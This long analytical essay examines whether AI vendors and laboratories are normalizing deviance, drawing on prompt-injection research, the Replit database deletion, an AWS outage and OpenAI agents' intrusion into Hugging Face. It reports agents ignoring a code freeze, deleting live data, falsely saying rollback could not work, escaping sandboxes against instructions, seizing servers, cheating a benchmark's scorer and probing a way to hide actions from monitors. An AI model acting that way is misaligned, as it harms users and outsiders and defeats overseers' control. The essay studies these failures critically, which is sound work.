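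Developers label the text that a model receives to show who wrote each part, but models don't reliably follow the labels. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a model can give more weight to the style of a passage than to its label. A model may therefore treat an outsider's text as its own reasoning if the text imitates that style. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a passage arguing that the problem might be unsolvable in today's models because an attacker can imitate any marker or claim any priority.

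Developers can still build safer systems around a model they can't fix. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL design, one agent acts on the user's instructions, while a second agent with no power to act reads the untrusted text. The software tracks which data came from outside and asks the user to approve only the risky steps. This is close to what Rehberger wants, but Willison said in April 2026 that he had not yet seen a good implementation.

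### What vendors say

OpenAI began offering "Lockdown Mode" to ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests, which gives an attacker fewer ways to receive stolen data. OpenAI warns on its help page that ChatGPT can still read hidden instructions in this mode, and that they could affect its answers. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful, but that it was worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed the mode, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined thief.

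Google made a similar admission about Antigravity, a coding tool it released in November 2025. Under "known issues" on its page for people who report security flaws, Google said hidden instructions could make Antigravity leak data or run code. The company said it was working on fixes, and it would not pay for reports of these problems.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was more optimistic. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, called the new Opus 5 model the company's "least prompt injectable" yet. He added that this was a bit buried in the system card, where Anthropic publishes its tests of the model. His colleague Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". In August Anthropic published results from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm it had commissioned to test agents on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's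 models running in auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions.

### How much 720 failed attacks prove

If the attempts were independent, 720 failures would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4 percent. But there was an average of ten attempts per scenario, and repeating one trick ten times provides much less evidence than trying ten different tricks. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of about 4 percent. Both figures apply only to attacks like those tested, and an attacker will look for others.

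Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail his AI assistant, which ran on an older Anthropic model, and use any trick they liked to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training was working, though he warned that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

Later in August, Rehberger announced an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It led the agent to download and run files containing a malicious program. In a few runs, the agent detected the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

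Willison first described this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the model hadn't followed an attacker's hidden instruction. Misleading files had given it a false idea of what it was running. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs', but the user's computer still ends up running someone else's program, and vendors learn little about other kinds of attack by testing for one.

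A defence that usually works may also be too weak against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison calls 97 percent effectiveness "a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who plants an instruction on a popular web page gets another attempt whenever another agent reads it.

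*The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should learn from the Victorians, who built bridges stronger than necessary because their iron was unreliable. Willison replied that this does not work for security, because flaws in iron occur at random, whereas an attacker searches for the weak point. He is right about leaked data, which nobody can get back, but a defence that stops 97 attacks in 100 is well worth having when a backup can undo the damage.

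### Informed consent or a shifted burden

A vendor can say that its customers know the risk and have accepted it. It has published the weakness, tested for it and offered them safer settings, and many of them are professional programmers. Informed customers can take precautions. When Willison wants an agent to read unfamiliar web pages, for example, he often runs it on Anthropic's machines and keeps private data away from it.

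There is also some evidence that vendors held products back. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, begun as an independent project in November 2025, that can read its owner's e-mail and act on it. Willison believes that Anthropic and OpenAI could have built one first but held off because they didn't know how to make it secure. If so, competition had not yet made them forget the danger, even though hundreds of thousands of people were willing to install OpenClaw despite it.

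The case against the vendors is that most users can't judge the risk they are accepting. Willison says his own precautions draw on 25 years of engineering experience, which the many people who fall for fraudulent e-mails don't have. The software company Notion let its agent connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub and left users to decide which connections to enable. Willison thought those users were unlikely to understand the threat. A connection that is reasonable alone may complete the trifecta when combined with others.

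Users have to bear some of that burden, because a vendor may not know what else they have connected to its agent. But the vendor chooses the default settings and has the test results.

A warning makes consent meaningful only if people can act on it. They can't watch for suspicious instructions that are invisible on the page. Lockdown Mode gives them a real choice, since they can turn it on and see which features they lose. A developer who works in a sandbox can also make an informed choice. But the warning mostly shifts blame onto an office worker who connects an agent to her mailbox and keeps the default settings.

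### Whether vendors had a standard

Rehberger's use of "deviance" depends on vendors having abandoned an earlier standard. He identifies that standard as the security rule that programs should not trust unchecked input. Programmers had followed this rule for years before language models arrived, and it is why they separate commands from data in databases. A company that enforces the rule for its website but drops it for its agent has departed from its own standard.

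This is a better answer than pointing to a future standard for AI, but the old rule only partly applies to coding agents. An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads, and one that ignored every instruction in a project's documentation could not install the project. A vendor therefore can't keep instructions out of an agent as it would keep them out of a database. It can still limit what the agent can do after reading them, and Rehberger's criticism is fair where a vendor omits limits it could have applied.

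Rehberger's claim about what the vendors believe is harder to support. He says they mistake a lack of attacks for security, but OpenAI and Google have published warnings that their products are vulnerable, so they have not forgotten the danger. To show normalization in Vaughan's strict sense, an investigator would need the vendors' internal reviews, to see whether they used each release to justify the next, and Rehberger had only the products and the vendors' public statements.

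Vendors have tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic closed the hole in its chat assistant, and OpenAI added Lockdown Mode. But Anthropic also stopped asking most users to approve each action by default, and *The Economist* observed that companies were releasing powerful tools with the whole trifecta built in. The companies seem more likely to be accepting the risk under production pressure than to have stopped seeing it.

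### The five questions for vendors

The weakest part of the vendors' case is their choice of baseline. Cherny compared Opus 5 with Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic compared auto mode with the average person clicking through prompts. Both comparisons show progress, but an agent can beat both baselines and still fall far short of what programmers expect from a database.

Vendors understand the cause of this weakness better than NASA understood why foam fell off the Shuttle. They know less about why training makes some attacks fail, so they can't confidently predict which new attacks will succeed.

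A vendor could set a reversal condition by committing to withdraw a feature if hidden instructions succeed above a certain rate in outside tests. Fixing a hole after someone reports it is useful, but it doesn't commit the vendor to anything in advance. Companies that use AI products have sometimes reversed course. The delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. The incident was embarrassing but cost the company little.

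Google gave conflicting signals about whether it still saw the weakness as an exception. With the label "known issues", Google admitted that the product falls short. But a researcher who had reported a different leak in Antigravity wrote that Google classified it as "intended behavior", which means there is nothing to fix. One researcher's post isn't enough to establish Google's policy. NASA's offices had also given the foam loss conflicting labels.

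People who never use the agent, such as the online shop's customers, have not consented to the risk at all and will not have seen the vendor's warning.

### Willison's predicted disaster

Willison expects this to end in what he calls a "Challenger disaster". In September 2025 he told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and he worried that people might not take the risk seriously until somebody did. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted in January that coding agents would have such a disaster within a year. Oxide and Friends, the podcast on which he made the prediction, cites Rehberger's essay beside it in *predictions 2026*.

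In April 2026 he told Lenny's Newsletter that he had made a version of the prediction every six months for three years, "and it hasn't happened". If each of those roughly six predictions had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all six failing would have been 1 in 64. He gave no odds, so nobody can score his predictions that precisely, but he clearly expected trouble sooner than it came.

Those misses don't show that the danger is small, because agents in 2023 could do much less harm than agents in 2026, and far fewer people used them. The defences have changed too. Willison thinks one reason OpenClaw has not caused a complete disaster is that Anthropic's Opus models mostly recognize unsafe instructions. He also says some OpenClaw users have lost Bitcoin wallets, though these losses are much smaller than the million-dollar theft he has in mind.

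In August 2026, responding to Anthropic's test results, he repeated that he had publicly predicted the disaster for that year and wrote that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong". He evidently did not count the July intrusion, in which AI laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if the project's instructions told it to. He planned to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

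The January prediction is a fairer test than the earlier warnings that something would happen "at some point", because it can turn out to be wrong. A large theft before the end of the year would show that the weakness was as dangerous as the vendors' own warnings suggested. But it would not settle whether Rehberger chose the right term, because the vendors may not have come to think of the weakness as normal.

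## Deleted databases and a cloud outage

Coding agents have caused accidents smaller than the disaster Willison expected. In July 2025 one deleted a company's live database, and in December another reportedly took an Amazon cloud service offline for 13 hours. An accident reflects normalized deviance only if people had noticed earlier departures from a standard and carried on. It may instead be the first problem caused by a badly set permission.

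### Nine days on Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a plain-language description. It also hosts the software, so people can publish an app without writing code. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting online software businesses, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, but he wasn't annoyed and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

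But by the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin was already working around "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. In a post on 18 July, Lemkin wrote that he had got up early the day before, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent rewrote the app's main pages that day, and then the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data.

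The database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked" at empty query results and run commands without permission. Newspapers repeated this answer, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days.

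The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. If Lemkin had believed this, he could have lost the data permanently, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation.

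### What Lemkin and Replit already knew

Lemkin imposed the freeze through instructions in his conversation with the model, and no separate control blocked commands that violated it. When Replit later introduced separate databases, it acknowledged that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent doing ordinary development work could therefore change or erase live records.

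Lemkin kept using the agent after noticing that it ignored freezes, which is the closest the story comes to normalization of deviance, at least in the popular sense. But he had not knowingly accepted a risk to the live data. SaaStr admits in its account that he and his colleagues never imagined that the two databases were one. He underestimated the damage the agent could do by ignoring a freeze because he didn't know what it could access. Nine days of one person's complaints are also weak evidence for applying a sociological term.

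Replit had more warning. Replit's *May 16, 2025* (2025) describes a release devoted to safety and security. The release added security scans and better ways to go back through an app's history, and it let users ask the agent to set up a database for them. It did not include separate databases. However, an undated summary of a Replit post about safe vibe coding lists separate databases along with several features similar to those in the May release, so the company had probably announced this fix two months before the accident. Lemkin wrote in a complaint on 19 July that Replit had been promising improvements "coming soon", which supports this.

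Other customers described the same problem in undated posts. One, jpascucci2, reported in *Change Management on Deployed Apps* that the agent deleted a database during an attempt to set up separate ones. That user recovered the data too.

If Replit had recognized the danger by May, it was selling the product while it worked on the repair, much as NASA kept flying in the summer of 1985 while engineers redesigned the booster joint. Replit may have decided to accept the risk for a few months, or the risk may have come to seem ordinary. Its release notes don't show which. It is also possible that its staff never held the product to a stricter standard. Professional developers have long kept test data and live data apart, but a service that began with prototypes had less reason to do so.

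### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The second accident happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and one system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a program runs in. Deleting and rebuilding one can be a sensible way to fix a fault in a test system, but customers of a live system lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

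Amazon disputed this in a February 2026 statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that had broader permissions than it should have had. The problem affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

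The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times reported Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The outage could have required both the broad permissions and the agent's choice of a drastic repair. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, holds the engineer responsible, as Amazon does, but adds that agents can cause damage in ways developers don't expect until it happens. Deciding that the engineer should have prevented the outage does little to establish how often an agent with the same permissions would choose deletion.

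The evidence about earlier incidents is harder to reconcile. Employees told the newspaper that an earlier disruption had involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees said that in both cases the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval such changes normally need, and that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their users, with the same permissions. If engineers saw the first disruption and kept letting agents change live systems alone, that would be a short run of accepted deviations.

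Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had earlier told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A second incident probably did happen, though perhaps not one that AWS customers could have noticed. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that nobody had noticed the broad permissions before the failure, in which case nobody could have normalized them.

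On this evidence, the December outage looks more like the first time a bad permission caused a failure than like normalization of deviance, though the missing second approval leaves some doubt. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which implies that engineers could previously skip it. It is not known whether they often did.

Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking adoption. Some later accounts exaggerated this target. A developer could have met it by asking an AI tool one coding question a week, so it added to production pressure but gave no one a direct reason to skip an approval.

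### The shop's outages in March

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours because of what the company called a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established".

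Amazon replied the next day that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Corey Quinn (2026) pointed out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks.

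The note described a trend over months, whereas Amazon counted outages over about a week, so both statements could be true. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the removal corrected an error or made the problem less visible to the people in the room.

Job cuts were another possible cause. Engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputed that the cuts had increased outages.

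Whatever caused the outages, the managers had not come to treat them as normal, since they called them a trend and asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about it. The safeguards they described did not yet exist, so this case is clearer evidence of a missing standard than of a forgotten one.

### Huang's three levels

Permission settings explain much of what went wrong at Replit and AWS, but correct permissions would not prevent every such accident. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay published by Tech Policy Press, Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026) argues that people and software check agents at the wrong level. A user authorizes a whole task, such as building a database, while the tool checks single operations, such as one command or one connection. Whether the outcome is harmful may depend on the whole sequence of operations. An approval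 record could show "forty-seven green lights", in Huang's phrase, without showing what the approved operations did together.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to speed up its order page. The agent asks to copy the orders into a new table, then to switch the shop over to it, and then to delete the old table. Each request is reasonable, and the developer reads and approves all three. But customers placed 40 orders between the copying and the switch, and those orders existed only in the old table, so the agent erased them when it deleted that table.

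Huang's examples fit the argument less well. At both Replit and AWS, a single operation did most of the damage, and a rule against deleting live systems, applied to each operation, would have stopped it. Neither company has published a record of approvals that looked sound. Huang also gives Amazon's target as 80 percent of each engineer's weekly work, far more than the Financial Times reported. The essay describes some 4,000 fake records as a cover-up of the Replit deletion, while The Register lists them only among the agent's other errors.

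In the essay's third and more useful example, a researcher at Meta named Yue let OpenClaw sort her e-mail and told it to suggest deletions but not act until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ended the program by hand. Yue and Lemkin had both set limits, but neither product kept them anywhere the model couldn't lose or override them.

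Huang wants people to approve an end state before the work begins. The essay cites a Google DeepMind proposal to give agents only tasks whose results software can verify. The proposal would also give each step limited authority, derived from the task it serves. For the order page, a program could count the orders in both tables and block the deletion until the counts matched.

An outcome check would work well when somebody knows what to count. Much of what people ask of agents is vaguer, and a check cannot cover a harm its author didn't think of. Huang accepts that many requests are vague, and argues that a person who can't specify the outcome has given the agent a licence rather than a task. An outcome check also has to run before anything irreversible happens, so somebody still has to identify the dangerous operations.

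Huang's gap can open in an afternoon without anyone's standards changing, while normalization takes longer. A team that keeps only approval logs would have trouble detecting either, just as NASA's signed reviews recorded each decision to fly but not how far the baseline had moved.

### What the companies changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days, Fortune (2025) reported. The main change was to give each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit, the agent and the published app find their database through a setting with the same name, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. If the agent runs a command to erase everything, the command therefore erases test data, whether or not the agent has understood a freeze.

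The change took time to reach everyone. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user was puzzled that a database full of live data was labeled as a development database. Another user explained that Replit had so far changed only the interface and would move existing apps later. For a while, then, some customers saw the label but did not yet have the protection it described.

Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that it had also given the agent access to Replit's documentation, to make false answers about recovery less likely. It improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing code. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze once the agent started changing code again.

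Lemkin's recovery shows why a company should test its backups before it needs them. He had a working backup but nearly gave up on it because he believed the agent. If he had restored one beforehand, he would have known that it worked, how long it took, and that Replit's rollback discarded everything after the saved point. A shop that restored Monday's backup on Wednesday would lose two days of orders.

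For Amazon, the closest equivalent of Replit's second database would be narrower credentials for its agents. An agent that shares an engineer's permissions can do anything the engineer can. A company could instead give the agent its own role, with permission to inspect a live environment but not to delete it. Amazon has said it added peer review, training and other safeguards, but not whether its agents now have separate permissions.

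The reported rule on senior engineers concerns Amazon's retail business, not AWS. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, but its reply did not explain the note. The rule may have been a dropped proposal or an existing practice that the note restated. Managers apparently planned some tighter controls. Fortune (2026) cites CNBC's report that they wanted "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

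Even if Amazon had adopted the rule, it would have helped with only some of these accidents. A senior engineer might catch a bad change before release, but she could not stop an agent that already had permission to delete an environment, and she might not hear about a colleague following bad advice from a wiki. The rule would also give senior engineers more changes to review, and at the company that doubled its output, reviewers did not comment on more changes when the number of changes rose.

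### Whether the incidents restored a standard

The accident led Replit to adopt a standard that professional developers already had. It did so through a design change that keeps working after people stop thinking about the accident and doesn't require anyone to type a warning in capitals.

Lemkin himself went back to Replit on 19 July, before the company had finished the repairs. The next day he complained that it was impossible to enforce a freeze, and within seconds the agent broke another freeze. He concluded that the product wasn't ready for commercial software. Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects, but he did. SaaStr later described him as "a mass convert" who had built more than a dozen AI-powered apps, which had been used over 800,000 times in total.

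He had some good reasons to return, since the agent could no longer erase live data so easily. He also told Fortune that he now knew AI tools "lie", and that next time he would challenge an agent's claim to have deleted his data. Expecting false answers and challenging them is more defensible than simply getting used to them, although it protects him only if he remembers to do it.

There is little evidence that companies elsewhere learned from Replit. A few days after Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly, a software writer, came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a user's files. This case involved a different agent and user, so it doesn't show that anyone had ignored a lesson, but Replit's repairs protected only Replit's customers. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index's survey of 30 leading agents, which found that the makers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluations,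 though they may have run tests without publishing them.

Employers' enthusiasm did not noticeably fade either. Orosz reported in March 2026 that Meta's managers were considering each engineer's token use when comparing performance. An engineer judged to have little impact now looked worse if she had also used little AI. No one has measured how many companies narrowed their agents' permissions after these accidents, so many may have done so quietly.

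Both accidents did little lasting damage, which made them easy to tolerate. Lemkin recovered his records, and Amazon's outage affected one tool for tracking costs. The near-miss experiments suggest that people often treat such outcomes as successes. Replit did not, perhaps because the accident had embarrassed it publicly and it had already planned the fix.

### The five questions after an accident

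Masad said the deletion should never have been possible, which is the right standard. Amazon compared Kiro with other developer tools and with manual work. That comparison is fair for deciding whether agents are worse than people, but it doesn't show that either should have had permission to delete a live service without a second approval.

Both companies understood how the agent had reached the live system, but neither has published a good explanation of why it deleted anything. Separate databases and narrower credentials make such an explanation less necessary because they limit what an agent can delete.

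Lemkin continued despite repeated violations of the freeze, so if he had a reversal condition, he did not act on it. Replit changed its design after the deletion, and AWS made peer review mandatory after the outage, but neither is known to have set such a condition in advance.

On the question of whether people still saw the practice as an exception, Lemkin knew that the agent was breaking his rules but not that his live data was exposed. Amazon's engineer may not have known how broad the permissions were. This lack of knowledge is the best reason to treat the accidents mainly as failures of design and access control, and only secondarily, if at all, as normalization of deviance.

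The executives in Lemkin's database had more to lose from a leak than from a deletion. The agent had access to their records from the start, and there is no sign that anyone asked the executives for permission.

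## AI laboratories whose agents broke into outside systems

At Replit and Amazon, agents damaged systems that their users had connected them to. In 2026, agents that several AI laboratories were testing got into other organizations' computers. The laboratories build the underlying models and study how they fail, so they have less excuse than Lemkin for not knowing what an agent could reach. OpenAI has published a detailed, dated record of what its agents did and when its staff found out.

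### The model that posted to GitHub

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which this model looked for faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark were to submit a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an obstacle at which earlier models had given up, and opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed it, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

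OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

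In one of those low-severity cases, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. Another agent might have been quicker, so this was a near miss, and the low rating may partly reflect luck, as the ratings in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments did. In another case, the model started a second coding agent in YOLO mode without needing to.

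Still, OpenAI noticed a departure from its rules, stopped, and made a change before continuing. It published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access. That same day, its staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test in a sandbox with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report published on 26 August.

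| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal server, and reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
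| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, replaced the server and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again on 8 July | Restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Did not yet know |
| 16–17 July | Still had access to OpenAI's internal server | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
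| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and told Hugging Face of the connection |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack.

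The entries for 27 June and 7 July matter most in deciding whether OpenAI had normalized anything. By 27 June some staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since the observations of May and June could stay with the teams that had made them without anyone hiding them.

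OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the result.

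The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen, which excludes the warnings of May and June. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one reader objected that the investigators could answer only seven set questions and could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. They also relied on an OpenAI model to read the records, and that model had played a small part in the attack. Another reader noted that OpenAI had let them return twice after their first two days. In a statement that beSpacific (2026) reprinted, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had marked. But those conclusions concern the agents, and OpenAI itself is the main source on what its staff knew and decided.

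Other laboratories have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems during testing, and Axios reports that Meta has said the same about its models. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Pauses and restarts

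By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the intrusion. It also paused its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the intrusion, because the model might be too capable at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is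 rewarded for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy.

The next escape came within weeks, in September. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The pause therefore began on 20 September.

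The public learned of the pause on 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on the halt hours after the disclosure. But dates OpenAI gave later suggest that it had already stopped work five days earlier because of the configuration error.

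Before restarting in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

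### Barkett and colleagues on the laboratories

Barkett and colleagues wrote their paper as these events unfolded. They compare the laboratories with NASA before Challenger, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. They use these cases to identify four mechanisms that let an organization drift towards disaster, and look for each one in AI development.

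Production pressure is the easiest to find. The laboratories compete with one another, and governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. Three of the four works they cite for this reversal date from 2014 to 2018, so those three can't show how any laboratory makes decisions today. OpenAI's report contains a better example. In its account of 27 June, OpenAI wrote that stopping the test "was not required", which suggests that continuing was the default and stopping needed a justification.

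A second mechanism is false assurance from past success. The authors argue that laboratories treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable model. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The intrusion does show that a test can harm outsiders, but not that OpenAI had relied on earlier uneventful tests when it designed this one.

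As evidence of structural secrecy, the paper cites the separation between safety researchers, product teams and leaders, and the public resignations of researchers who complained that products came before safety. The resignations are weak evidence of secrecy, because people who resign over a disagreement have usually already argued about it inside the organization. They better fit Perrow's view, in which people with less power lose such arguments. The observations that did not reach OpenAI's incident leaders are much closer to what Vaughan described.

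The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. At Boeing, company employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI laboratories likewise write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. But Barkett and colleagues themselves describe the governance of AI as embryonic, and the laboratories never had independent oversight that could erode. The lack of it is a serious weakness, but a different one from Boeing's.

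The paper argues that the conditions it describes fit with normalization, but cautions that "consistency is not proof", since the resignations and revised safety policies would also fit with organizations that are learning in difficult circumstances. It grants that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. It argues that this awareness won't prevent normalization if the organization that produces it stays the same, but acknowledges that this is easier to assert than to verify.

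### Telling learning from normalization

To distinguish learning from normalization of deviance, Barkett and colleagues propose collecting successive versions of the laboratories' safety policies and recording what changed and when. They expect a laboratory that is learning to revise its policies after new information about safety and make its limits stronger or more precise, and one that is normalizing deviance to make its policies more permissive after competitors' moves.

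OpenAI's conduct in August is consistent with learning. After an intrusion and new evidence about Astra, it announced that it would revise its safety policy and described stricter rules. A change at Anthropic in February is consistent with normalization of deviance. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it withdrew the promise, with an argument based on what happens when one developer pauses and others do not.

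Yet Anthropic's change also shows a flaw in the test. The test can distinguish changes driven by safety from changes driven by competition, but a laboratory can make a competitive change without losing sight of its original standard. Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. A laboratory that openly decides to take more risk because of its rivals is accepting a risk under production pressure, whether or not the decision is wise.

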